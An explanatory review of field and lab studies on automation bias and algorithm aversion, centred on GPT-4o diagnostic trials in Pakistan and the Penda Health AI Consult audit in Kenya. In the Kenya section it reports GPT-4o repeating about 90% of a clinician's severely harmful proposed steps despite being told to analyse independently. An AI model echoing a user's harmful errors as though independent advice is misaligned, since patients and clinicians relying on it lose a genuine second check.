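# Field evidence on automation bias and algorithm aversion in resource-poor settings

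## What over-reliance and under-reliance are, and how a trial can measure them

A decision aid is a tool that gives a person a recommendation, score, forecast or alert and leaves the decision to that person. In low- and middle-income countries, clinics use such tools to suggest diagnoses, farm programmes use them to recommend fertiliser doses or forecast rain, and lenders use them to score applicants. Some are little more than paper flowcharts turned into software. Others run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and produces written answers. In both cases, a person reviews the output and can reject or change it. This arrangement is usually called human oversight, and many people count on it to make the tools safe.

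A person who receives automated advice can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, as when a nurse treats a child with pneumonia for malaria because an app listed malaria first. Under-reliance means not following correct advice, as when a farmer sows on the usual date despite a correct forecast of late rains. A loan officer over-relies by lending to a high scorer who then defaults, and under-relies by turning away a sound borrower whom the score favoured.

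Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what happened, whatever the reason, while automation bias and algorithm aversion describe states of mind. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it produces over-reliance. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it came from an algorithm, and it is only one of several causes of under-reliance. Over-reliance can also occur without automation bias. For example, the nurse may have checked everything there was to check and found no evidence against malaria.

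### Where the ideas come from

The terms for over-reliance and under-reliance come from research on people who supervise machines. In a 1997 paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on a system and "disuse" for neglect of it. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Clinicians know a version of this as alert fatigue, in which people ignore warnings after seeing too many that did not matter. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports that Mosier and Skitka coined "automation bias" in 1996 for the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

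Dzindolet and colleagues also describe early attempts to measure both errors. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. One group saw an automated detector's answer before giving their own. They erred 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so misuse was the bigger problem. In separate studies, students saw the detector's answer only after giving their own, and later chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own decisions or the detector's. Among those who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own decisions. The studies measured different outcomes, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that the timing of advice can determine which error dominates.

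Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion*. Across five studies, people forecast how business students would perform or how US states would rank in air passengers, then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. People who had first seen the model's forecasts alongside the true results, and so had seen its errors, chose the model less often than people who had not. Yet the model's forecasts were more accurate in every study, and 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

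In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) object to the common use of this finding as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. They argue that it concerns people who have seen an algorithm fail, and that people in the same studies without that experience chose the model more often than the human. In their own first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, all received the same advice (163 pounds), and guessed again. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. They also found that experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Xin Qin and colleagues reconcile the two results in a meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). They conclude that people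 prefer AI only where it seems more capable than a human and the task seems to need no personal touch. The meta-analysis covers 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants, by MIT Sloan's count.

The useful part of Logg's design for field trials is how it labels advice. People discount advice from anybody, so someone who rejects an algorithm's advice may distrust algorithms or may just be confident in their own judgment. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by labelling the same advice sometimes as an algorithm's and sometimes as a person's.

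### Acceptance and selectivity

The basic measure is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that users follow. The overall rate is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two hypothetical nurses each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70 of 100 | 0 points |
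| Nurse B | 68 of 80 (85%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 70 of 100 | 75 points |

Selectivity is the acceptance rate for right advice minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice. Nurse A's selectivity is zero, so she could get the same result by accepting advice at random. Fourteen of her patients get the wrong treatment on the tool's advice, compared with two of Nurse B's. Both nurses override the tool equally often, so an audit that counted only overrides would rate them the same.

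*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists other common measures, such as how often people switch their answer to the AI's and how far they shift an estimate towards it. It also points out that appropriate reliance means both following good advice and rejecting bad advice, so a study has to measure both. This requires researchers to know which advice was right. A panel of doctors can often judge whether a diagnosis was right. It is harder to judge advice in farming, where the harvest also depends on the weather, and in lending, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. This is one reason trials in farming and credit mostly report whether people followed the advice, without separating right advice from wrong.

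A trial also needs enough wrong advice to measure how often people follow it. If a tool errs once in twenty cases, a trial with 200 cases yields about ten errors. Some researchers therefore plant errors in the advice, as in a trial with doctors in Pakistan.

A second complication is that people may already agree with the advice. If a nurse thinks a patient has malaria before the app shows malaria, her diagnosis matches the advice but doesn't show that she relied on it. Most laboratory studies handle this by having people decide, see the advice, and then decide again, as did 20 of the 22 reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). However, the soldier slides suggest that forcing people to commit first may make them more stubborn, and few busy clinics work that way.

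*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. When people's own judgement clashed with the AI's, they adopted right advice in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. They adopted about 20% of the wrong advice, so selectivity, the gap between the two adoption rates, was roughly 14 points. Most of the loss came from under-reliance, since the AI was right 77% of the time. Berger and colleagues separate two causes that an acceptance rate combines, which are how willing a person is to take advice at all and how well that person can tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction. The two causes need different remedies, because encouragement may raise willingness, but someone who cannot tell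 good advice from bad will then accept more of both.

### Why benefit is a different quantity

Most field trials compare people who have a tool with people who do not. This measures the tool's benefit, which is what a health ministry or a bank usually wants to know, but it does not show how people treat the tool's advice.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose each decision has two options, a person alone is right with probability *h*, and the tool is right with probability *a*. When the two disagree, the person adopts right advice with probability *R* and wrong advice with probability *W*. If their mistakes are independent and people keep their answer whenever the tool agrees, the accuracy formula that Berger and colleagues use reduces to:

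gain from the tool = (1 − *h*) × *a* × *R* − *h* × (1 − *a*) × *W*

The first term counts mistakes that the tool corrects, and the second counts right answers that it turns wrong. If people are right half the time and the tool is right 80% of the time, the gain is 0.4*R* − 0.1*W*. Someone who adopts a third of all contrary advice, right or wrong, gains ten percentage points, and so does someone who adopts a quarter of the right advice and none of the wrong. The first person's selectivity is 0 and the second's is 25 points, but a trial comparing "tool" with "no tool" would show the same gain for both.

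A result of no benefit is just as ambiguous. People may have ignored a good tool, or they may have adopted a fifth of its right advice and four fifths of its wrong advice, so that the harm cancelled the help. A strong tool can also hide a complete lack of checking. If everyone in this example followed it every time, accuracy would rise from 50% to 80% and patients would be better off on average, but nobody would catch the tool's errors in the remaining 20% of cases.

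### Why people refuse good advice

In resource-poor settings, people often don't follow an algorithm's advice for practical reasons that researchers may mistake for aversion. A clinician may agree that a child needs a certain antibiotic but have none in stock. A farmer may believe a fertiliser recommendation but lack the cash to buy it before planting. A health worker with forty people in the queue may never open the advice.

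People may also refuse advice because they have better private information. A loan officer may know that an applicant's shop burned down last week, which no credit score yet reflects. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that a rational person ignores an aid whenever doing so brings the better result. If the officer is right about the shop, refusing the advice correctly filters out a bad recommendation and raises selectivity. Refusals caused by the empty shelf, by contrast, lower acceptance of right advice but are not evidence about the clinician's judgement.

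A trial can separate these causes if it records why people did not follow a recommendation, or if it removes one obstacle for a randomly chosen group, for instance by giving some farmers the money to follow the recommendation. Otherwise, the trial can show only that people did not follow it.

### Why a wrong match need not be the tool's doing

A similar problem arises in measuring over-reliance. If a doctor writes down the same wrong diagnosis that an AI proposed, the AI may have misled the doctor, or the case may have been misleading and led both to the same error independently. Counting matches cannot distinguish these explanations, so a trial needs to run the AI on some doctors' cases without showing them its output.

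*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) made that comparison in Spain. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. An LLM-based assistant followed every conversation and produced diagnoses. The researchers randomized, case by case, whether the doctor could see its diagnoses.

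When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of cases, after statistical adjustment, compared with 38.8% for doctors who never saw it. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about two thirds of the apparent over-reliance would have happened without the suggestion. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval (−2.7 to 36.8 points) is compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

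In the unadjusted counts, doctors who saw the assistant's suggestions matched 82% of the right ones and 57% of the wrong ones, a gap of 25 points. Doctors who didn't see the suggestions had almost the same gap, 24 points (64% against 40%), because a correct diagnosis is easier to reach independently than any particular wrong one. The 25-point gap alone therefore doesn't show that doctors who saw the suggestions were separating good advice from bad.

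After doctors saw the advice, their matches with it rose by about 17 percentage points, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. This hints that the advice swayed them regardless of its quality, but matches had less room to rise where the advice was right. Dividing the actual rise by the largest possible rise, as Berger and colleagues do for studies with a separate control group, gives an acceptance rate of about 50% for right advice and 28% for wrong advice. By this measure, the doctors did distinguish between the two, but only 98 consultations involved a wrong suggestion, far too few to be sure.

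The benefit was fairly clear. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. But doctors in both groups were barred from consulting reference works, which probably exaggerates the tool's benefit. The study is also small, comes from a rich country, and lists the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, among its authors' affiliations, so it is best read as a demonstration of the method.

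### What differs in resource-poor settings

The people in these experiments were mostly students, online workers and specialists. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people, often on tasks unrelated to their work. The review reports that people who lack expertise in a task rely on AI more heavily, especially as the task gets harder, and this pattern may also hold in resource-poor settings.

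Training is often shorter where resources are scarce. A Kenyan clinical officer diagnoses and prescribes independently after a three-year diploma. A Nigerian community health extension worker also has a three-year diploma and normally works under a nurse or physician, who may be hours away. A junior doctor in a large Madrid hospital who doubts a suggestion can ask a senior colleague or order a blood test. A health worker in a rural clinic may be able to do neither, which leaves even a sceptical one with little evidence to check the suggestion against. Low selectivity there could be due more to this lack of evidence than to carelessness.

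The tools may also suit these settings less well. A model trained mostly on patients in rich countries can misjudge which diseases are likely in a malaria district, and a fertiliser formula based on distant test plots can miss the peculiarities of a particular field. Wrong advice is then more common, and local knowledge is more useful. Having fewer ways to check advice should increase over-reliance, but a poorly suited tool gives people better reason to reject its advice, so a low acceptance rate in these settings may reflect good judgement.

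## Pakistan: trained doctors given advice with planted errors

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues tested whether doctors with AI training would catch an AI's mistakes. They recruited 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could use conventional reference sources and, if they chose, a recommendation from GPT-4o, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2024.

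Half the doctors, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The registration record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

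Bihorac (2026) retells one of these cases in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that grew worse through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease. The altered recommendation proposed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, that the doctors had never received. A doctor could have caught this error without a laboratory or a senior colleague by checking the recommendation against the case notes, which included the antibodies but no electromyogram.

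Three doctors who did not know the group assignments marked the answers. Under the plan filed before the trial, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), answers earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the choice of a top diagnosis, and sensible next steps. The total, as a percentage, is the diagnostic reasoning score. A participant who put ALS first could still earn points by listing myasthenia gravis second, so the researchers reported the mark for the top diagnosis separately.

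| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval in the preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

### The effect of a single wrong recommendation

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because half of the treatment group's advice was sound. If the planted errors did not affect how doctors performed on the three cases with sound advice, the whole gap came from the other three and would be twice as large there, at 28 points on the reasoning score and about 37 on the top diagnosis. The doctors' unadjusted scores would then have been about 62% on both measures when the advice was wrong.

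The assumption could be wrong, because a doctor who spotted the invented electromyogram may have trusted the next recommendation less, even if it was right. Some of the loss would then have come from cases where the advice was correct, and doubling the loss would overstate the harm from each error.

NEJM Clinician, a digest for practising doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the planted errors could not have misled the rest. If those who consulted it opened every recommendation, and the rest did equally well in both groups, each wrong recommendation read lowered the reasoning score by about 40 points. Directly comparing doctors who consulted ChatGPT with those who didn't would be less informative, because the doctors chose whether to consult it, and those who did may have been less sure of the cases to begin with.

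Scores also varied more in the treatment group, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7. Under the same doubling assumption, the standard deviation on the flawed cases alone was about 35. This could mean that some doctors caught an error and kept most of their marks while others built their whole answer on it, although some errors may also have been harder to spot than others.

### What access to the tool was worth

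The same team had already measured the benefit of GPT-4o in a trial that ran from December 2024 to May 2025, published in *Nature Health* as *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Of the 60 doctors who enrolled, 58 finished, and all had taken a 20-hour course. Both groups could use conventional resources, and one could also use GPT-4o. The doctors with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% on the reasoning score and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took just over ten minutes per case.

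The same model raised scores by 27.5 points in one trial, and errors in its advice lowered them by 14 in the other. These results are compatible because the model's advice was usually good in the first trial, while in the second the researchers made half of it bad for one group. If each wrong recommendation lowers the score for that case by 28 points, a tool that errs in one case in twenty lowers the average by 1.4 points compared with a tool that never errs. That loss is small compared with the gain from having the tool, but it falls entirely on the one patient in twenty whose doctor receives wrong advice.

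The first trial also contains evidence of under-reliance. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5). Some doctors may have rejected good advice, and others may have asked poor questions or not asked at all, but the score doesn't show which of these happened. Copying the model throughout would also have been a mistake, because the doctors outperformed it in 31% of cases, which involved red flags and contextual factors, according to LUMS, Qazi's university.

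### Lost help and active harm

Interpreting the 14-point drop is harder than it looks, because the comparison group had sound advice. On a flawed case, the treatment group lost a good recommendation as well as gaining a bad one. As before, let *h* be the probability that a doctor working alone is right, and *R* and *W* the probabilities of adopting contrary advice that is right or wrong. The doctor ends up right with probability *h* + (1 − *h*) × *R* after right advice and *h* × (1 − *W*) after wrong advice. The difference is:

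gap per flawed case = (1 − *h*) × *R* + *h* × *W*

The first term is help that the doctor no longer gets, and only the second is harm from being misled. If *h* is 60%, a doctor who adopts half of the right advice and none of the wrong advice produces a gap of 20 points. A doctor who adopts a fifth of both produces the same gap. The first doctor never over-relies on the advice, but a trial of this design would make the two look equally biased.

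Much of the drop in scores could come from losing correct advice rather than from being misled. Access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points in the first trial, close to the 28-point loss estimated above for each planted error. Taken literally, this would mean that doctors given a wrong recommendation did about as well as doctors given none. The comparison is loose, because the unmodified-advice group in the second trial scored far above the assisted group in the first (84.9% against 71.4%), so the doctors, the cases or the form of the advice must have differed. Still, neither trial shows that wrong advice left doctors worse off than working alone. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a summary of a talk, describes the 14-point drop as "relative to unassisted physicians", but the trial had no unassisted group.

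Studies that did measure unaided performance suggest that part of the gap probably arose because the flawed advice made doctors less accurate than they would have been alone. In a 2023 trial led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 US clinicians judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Their baseline accuracy was 73%, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. Bihorac reports that it fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model.

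Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both terms of the formula in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, then saw an LLM's answers with cited sources and could revise their own. The errors were the model's own, not planted. When the doctors were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they gave up their answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. Their selectivity was therefore 29 points among cases where the advice could change the outcome. Since these doctors were right 70.8% of the time unaided, the formula gives a gap of about 44 points between right and wrong advice, with 19 points from lost help and 25 from harm. If the Lahore doctors behaved similarly, more than half of their loss was harm,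 but they may not have.

Chanda and colleagues also asked the doctors whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. Doctors who saw no support for a wrong answer kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported it. The numbers are small, and doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support in the sources. But the invented electromyogram in the Lahore case offered the same kind of false support, and an error that comes with evidence may be much harder to reject than a wrong answer alone.

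### How far the result carries

A clinic would soon stop using a tool that is wrong half the time, and the live tools in later sections, such as the adviser in Kenya, err far less often, so the 14-point average is a poor forecast of the damage in practice. The estimate per error may still be accurate, or even too low, because a doctor who has just read fifty sound recommendations has less reason to check the next one than a doctor who has met three errors in six cases.

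*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study of 27 radiologists that suggests how large the effect can be after a tool has earned trust. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These drops of 60 and 37 points are at least as large as the one in Lahore, but the radiologists could not avoid seeing the suggestion, and reading an image differs from reasoning through a case history. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

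The Lahore result is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers planned for 25 doctors per group, which would let them detect a difference of 8 points or more, and they found a difference of 14 points with 22 per group. Having only three flawed cases is a more serious limit. How often doctors catch an error depends on how hard it is to spot, so three other errors might have produced a much larger or smaller drop. The doctors were also volunteers who had finished a course on AI, so they were probably more interested in the technology than most of their colleagues.

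The doctors worked from written cases, so they could not check the advice by asking a patient another question or examining the eyelids again. They also had more than twelve minutes per case, which a doctor with a full waiting room might not have. It is unclear which difference matters more. GPT-4o's age hardly affects the over-reliance result, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. It matters more for the benefit found in the first trial, which could be larger with a current model.

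### Training and voluntary use as safeguards

The planted-error trial shows that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the tool are not enough, even together, to neutralise errors in its advice. If the doctors had reliably caught the errors and then reasoned as well as the comparison group, the two groups would have scored about the same. This conclusion holds regardless of how much of the gap in scores came from losing the help of correct advice and how much came from being misled by the errors.

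Neither trial can show whether the training helped, because every participant was trained. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points, or 14. Qazi's talk summary credits a "structured AI literacy intervention" with the 27.5-point gain in the first trial, but the researchers randomized access to GPT-4o and gave the course to both groups. Isolating the course's effect on over-reliance would require randomizing the training too, and giving flawed advice to both trained and untrained doctors.

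Comparisons with other trials do not show whether the Lahore course contributed to the gain in Pakistan. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial of LLM access with US doctors, who scored 76% with an LLM and 74% without. The gain in Pakistan was much larger, but the Pakistani doctors without the tool scored only 43%, which left far more room for improvement.

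There is even less evidence on other courses, and the two studies described here had no control groups. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* reports that doctors who used AI after a tailored course scored higher on simulated cases than they had before it. They also believed AI was more accurate than they had thought before the course. Like any encouragement, that could make them more likely to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 US medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked through a case with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose once they could use the chatbot, but that does not show whether the lecture helped them spot its mistakes.

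Knowing that AI makes mistakes may not lead people to check it. In *The Verification Gap*, Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 373 medical students, doctors and academics in Pakistan about their use of AI in research. About 86% said they had changed how they used AI after finding output that was wrong or fabricated, yet 59% said they usually did not verify its output before using it. The researchers recruited through social media and did not ask about patient care, where the stakes might make people more careful. Still, the results suggest that the algorithm aversion Dietvorst and colleagues saw after people watched a model err is far from universal.

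When use is voluntary, doctors can skip advice they do not need, but they cannot tell which recommendations are right before opening them. They are also likely to seek help on the cases that puzzle them, where they are least able to recognise a bad answer.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in which the Lahore team tested giving doctors a warning with each recommendation. The team gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in the advice for three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the same advice without these signals (95% confidence interval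 1.4 to 13.9).

Training had therefore left room for improvement. The team calls the signals a nudge, but the rating also gave doctors new information, in effect a check by three other models. It should work well against planted errors, since the other models are unlikely to make the same ones. It may work less well against a model's natural mistakes, which other models may share.

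## Kenya, 2024: an AI adviser that clinicians could consult on request

The Lahore trials used written cases and planted errors, but Penda Health, a Kenyan social enterprise, has evidence on how clinicians respond to a tool's own mistakes when treating real patients. Its 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi are open day and night and together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and then a year of supervised internship, provide most of the care.

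In February 2024, Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic patient record. Pressing it sent the visit notes, without identifying details, to GPT-4o, which commented on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. The clinician chose the kind of answer, such as a comprehensive review or a one-paragraph summary, and could ignore the advice. From July to September 2024, clinicians used AI Consult in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (46.8%).

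Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined 1,469 of these visits in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. The study is an audit of records, with no control group of visits without the tool. It is useful because it measures both over-reliance and under-reliance in live care.

### What the reviewers found

The team recruited 30 Kenyan doctors to compare the notes clinicians wrote before using AI Consult, the tool's answer, and the final notes. The doctors attributed a change to the tool only if the change matched something specific in the answer and differed from the original notes. Most records had one reviewer, but a second doctor independently reviewed a random tenth.

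The reviewers judged that 99% of answers were in line with local guidelines and 86% were helpful. In one case, a clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman. GPT-4o flagged possible anaemia based on her blood results, and the clinician added this to the notes.

In 917 visits (62%), clinicians made no change in response to the advice. This isn't always under-reliance, because sound notes may need no correction. But in 547 visits, the reviewers found a safety concern in the original notes, most often an unsuitable drug or a failure to consider an important diagnosis. The advice led clinicians to remove or reduce a risk in 118 of these visits. In another 420, they continued with the risky plan, although GPT-4o offered helpful guidance in 362 of them.

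The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and rated the concern as major in 37 and minor in 78. Clinicians appeared to adopt this advice in 67 of the 115 visits (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and found no patient harmed as a result.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier internal check, Penda's quality team rated none of 99 answers unsafe. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 99 would be less than one in a thousand. The two groups of reviewers therefore probably applied different standards or saw different kinds of answers.

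One reviewer's strictness also affected the later count. That doctor accounted for 10 of the 37 major cases, or 27%, although no reviewer handled more than about 8% of the records. Without those ten, the number of harmful answers would fall to 105, but the share that clinicians adopted would hardly change. It would be between 54% and 64%, depending on how many of the ten they had adopted.

### Did clinicians prefer the harmful advice?

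Agweyu and colleagues compare the 58% adoption rate for harmful advice with 22% for beneficial advice, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice. The 22% appears to be 118 of the 538 visits in which clinicians either reduced a risk or carried on with it. But GPT-4o gave no helpful guidance in 58 of those visits. Excluding them gives 118 of 480, or about 25%.

| Outcome | Visits | Out of | Rate |
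|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice adopted, fully or partly | 67 | 115 | 58% |
| Harmful advice adopted fully | 25 | 115 | 22% |
| Risk reduced, fully or partly, among visits with a risk | 118 | 538 | 22% |
| Risk reduced, fully or partly, among visits with helpful guidance | 118 | 480 | 25% |
| Risk removed fully, among visits with helpful guidance | 67 | 480 | 14% |

The two rates in Kenya measure different things, so the selectivity they give, about −34 points (25% minus 58%), can't be taken at face value. If it were, it would mean that clinicians would have done better by accepting advice at random, whereas the dermatology doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues had a selectivity of 29 points. The gap between the Kenyan rates is too large to be chance.

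Harmful advice counted as adopted if it appeared in the final notes, but helpful advice counted only if it reduced an existing risk. Suppose a clinical officer plans to give an antibiotic to a child with a cold, and the AI also recommends one. This counts as adopting harmful advice, even though the officer's plan has not changed. If the officer rightly plans no antibiotic and the AI also recommends none, the visit does not count towards the 25%. Advice that matches the officer's original plan can therefore raise the figure for harmful advice but not the figure for helpful advice.

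Prior agreement would have to explain about 51 of the 67 adoptions to close the gap. Excluding those 51, clinicians would have adopted 16 of the remaining 64 harmful answers, also 25%.

### Evidence for prior agreement

Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the major cases and found that many were matters of judgement and most were omissions. For example, GPT-4o had endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. About a third of all the harmful answers left out a critical diagnosis, an omission that a clinician can "adopt" simply by not thinking of the diagnosis either.

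GPT-4o is also unusually prone to repeating what clinicians tell it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on difficult published cases, along with notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed unsuitable next steps. The models were told to do their own analysis, but GPT-4o still repeated about 90% of the steps that doctors had rated as potentially causing severe harm, compared with 31% for a version of Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model. The cases were much rarer and harder than a typical visit to a Penda clinic, but they show how an AI adviser can repeat a clinician's mistake as if it were independent advice.

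An AI that repeats a clinician's opinion in this way can do harm even when the notes don't change. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The experts stayed closer to the AI's estimate when it resembled their own earlier mistake, and they were more confident when the two agreed. A Kenyan clinician who asks the AI for a second opinion and gets their own opinion back may stop looking for an error.

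Other counts in the audit suggest that mistakes already in the clinicians' notes explain only a few of the adoptions. Reviewers found a safety concern in the original notes of 547 visits, and in 538 of these the clinician either reduced the risk or carried on with it. Agweyu and colleagues count the visits with harmful advice separately, so at most nine of those visits can have had a concern in the original notes. If GPT-4o had often endorsed written errors, the reviewers should have flagged the notes from more of those visits. They may have judged the same treatment differently in the original notes and in the AI's answer, but the counts are hard to reconcile with the account of the major cases.

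Clinicians may also have agreed with advice before writing anything down, since they could request it before entering a diagnosis or prescription. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot know what the clinicians already had in mind.

In the Spanish simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors matched 40% of the assistant's wrong suggestions without ever seeing them. If Kenyan clinicians would also have matched 40% of the harmful advice unprompted, the advice changed the outcome in about 18% of cases, out of the 60% where it could have. That is an adoption rate of about 30% (18/60), close to the 25% for helpful advice. The 40% is only an illustration, because the Spanish cases were deliberately difficult, but the contrast between harmful and helpful advice depends heavily on this number, which nobody measured in Kenya.

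### Adding to a plan and reversing one

If the counts are accurate and most harmful advice arrived when the original notes were sound, the gap has another possible explanation. The audit counted advice as helpful only if it corrected something the clinician had already written. Harmful advice could add to the notes, and its most common fault was an unsuitable medicine, in 54 of the 115 visits. Adding a drug takes less effort than reversing a decision, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it, as the students in the soldier experiments seemed to do. Clinicians may therefore have accepted additions more readily than corrections, without having any preference for bad advice.

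A stricter measure counts only cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) used this measure in the tumour-cell experiment and found a rate of about 7%. The same rate cannot be calculated from the Kenyan notes, because missing text in a half-finished record is not a first judgement.

The audit gives better evidence of under-reliance. In 362 visits, about a quarter of the sample, the reviewers saw a risk in the notes and helpful guidance on the screen, but the clinician kept to the original plan. Penda's internal check had also found many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct, practical feedback. The reviewers thought that 294 of the 547 original concerns had little or no likelihood of causing harm, and a busy clinician might reasonably have ignored advice about those. But they rated the possible harm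 as severe or life-threatening in 137 visits, where ignoring good advice is harder to defend.

The advice reduced a risk in 118 visits and added harmful content to the notes in 67. The first count is higher because good advice was far more common than bad advice.

### Which consultations the audit covers

The 1,469 visits are not typical of how clinicians used the tool, because the researchers sampled only visits in which the clinician requested the comprehensive review, which ran to several paragraphs. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that this option accounted for only 15% of requests between February and the start of October 2024, against 61% for the short summary. Clinicians in that study said the long version was better for learning and for complex cases. Those who read it to learn may not intend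 to change their notes, and those with a puzzling case may be especially open to advice.

The reviewers also considered only the first answer in each visit, although clinicians sometimes asked again. Because clinicians chose when to press the button, the audit leaves out visits in which they felt sure of themselves. Obong’o and colleagues suspect that overconfidence kept some clinicians from asking when advice would have helped. Partly for this reason, Penda replaced the button in 2025 with a version that checked every visit automatically.

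### Visible mistakes and distrust

Some of GPT-4o's mistakes would have been obvious to clinicians in Nairobi. It read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision", when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at the city's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Agweyu and colleagues found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 answers (3.4%), including 14 that garbled an abbreviation or misidentified a drug.

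Even at the low rate of 3.4%, clinicians would have seen such mistakes regularly. Penda has about 100 clinical officers, so 36,670 consultations in three months is roughly 28 a week for each officer. If the short answers were wrong as often as the long ones, each officer saw about one such mistake a week.

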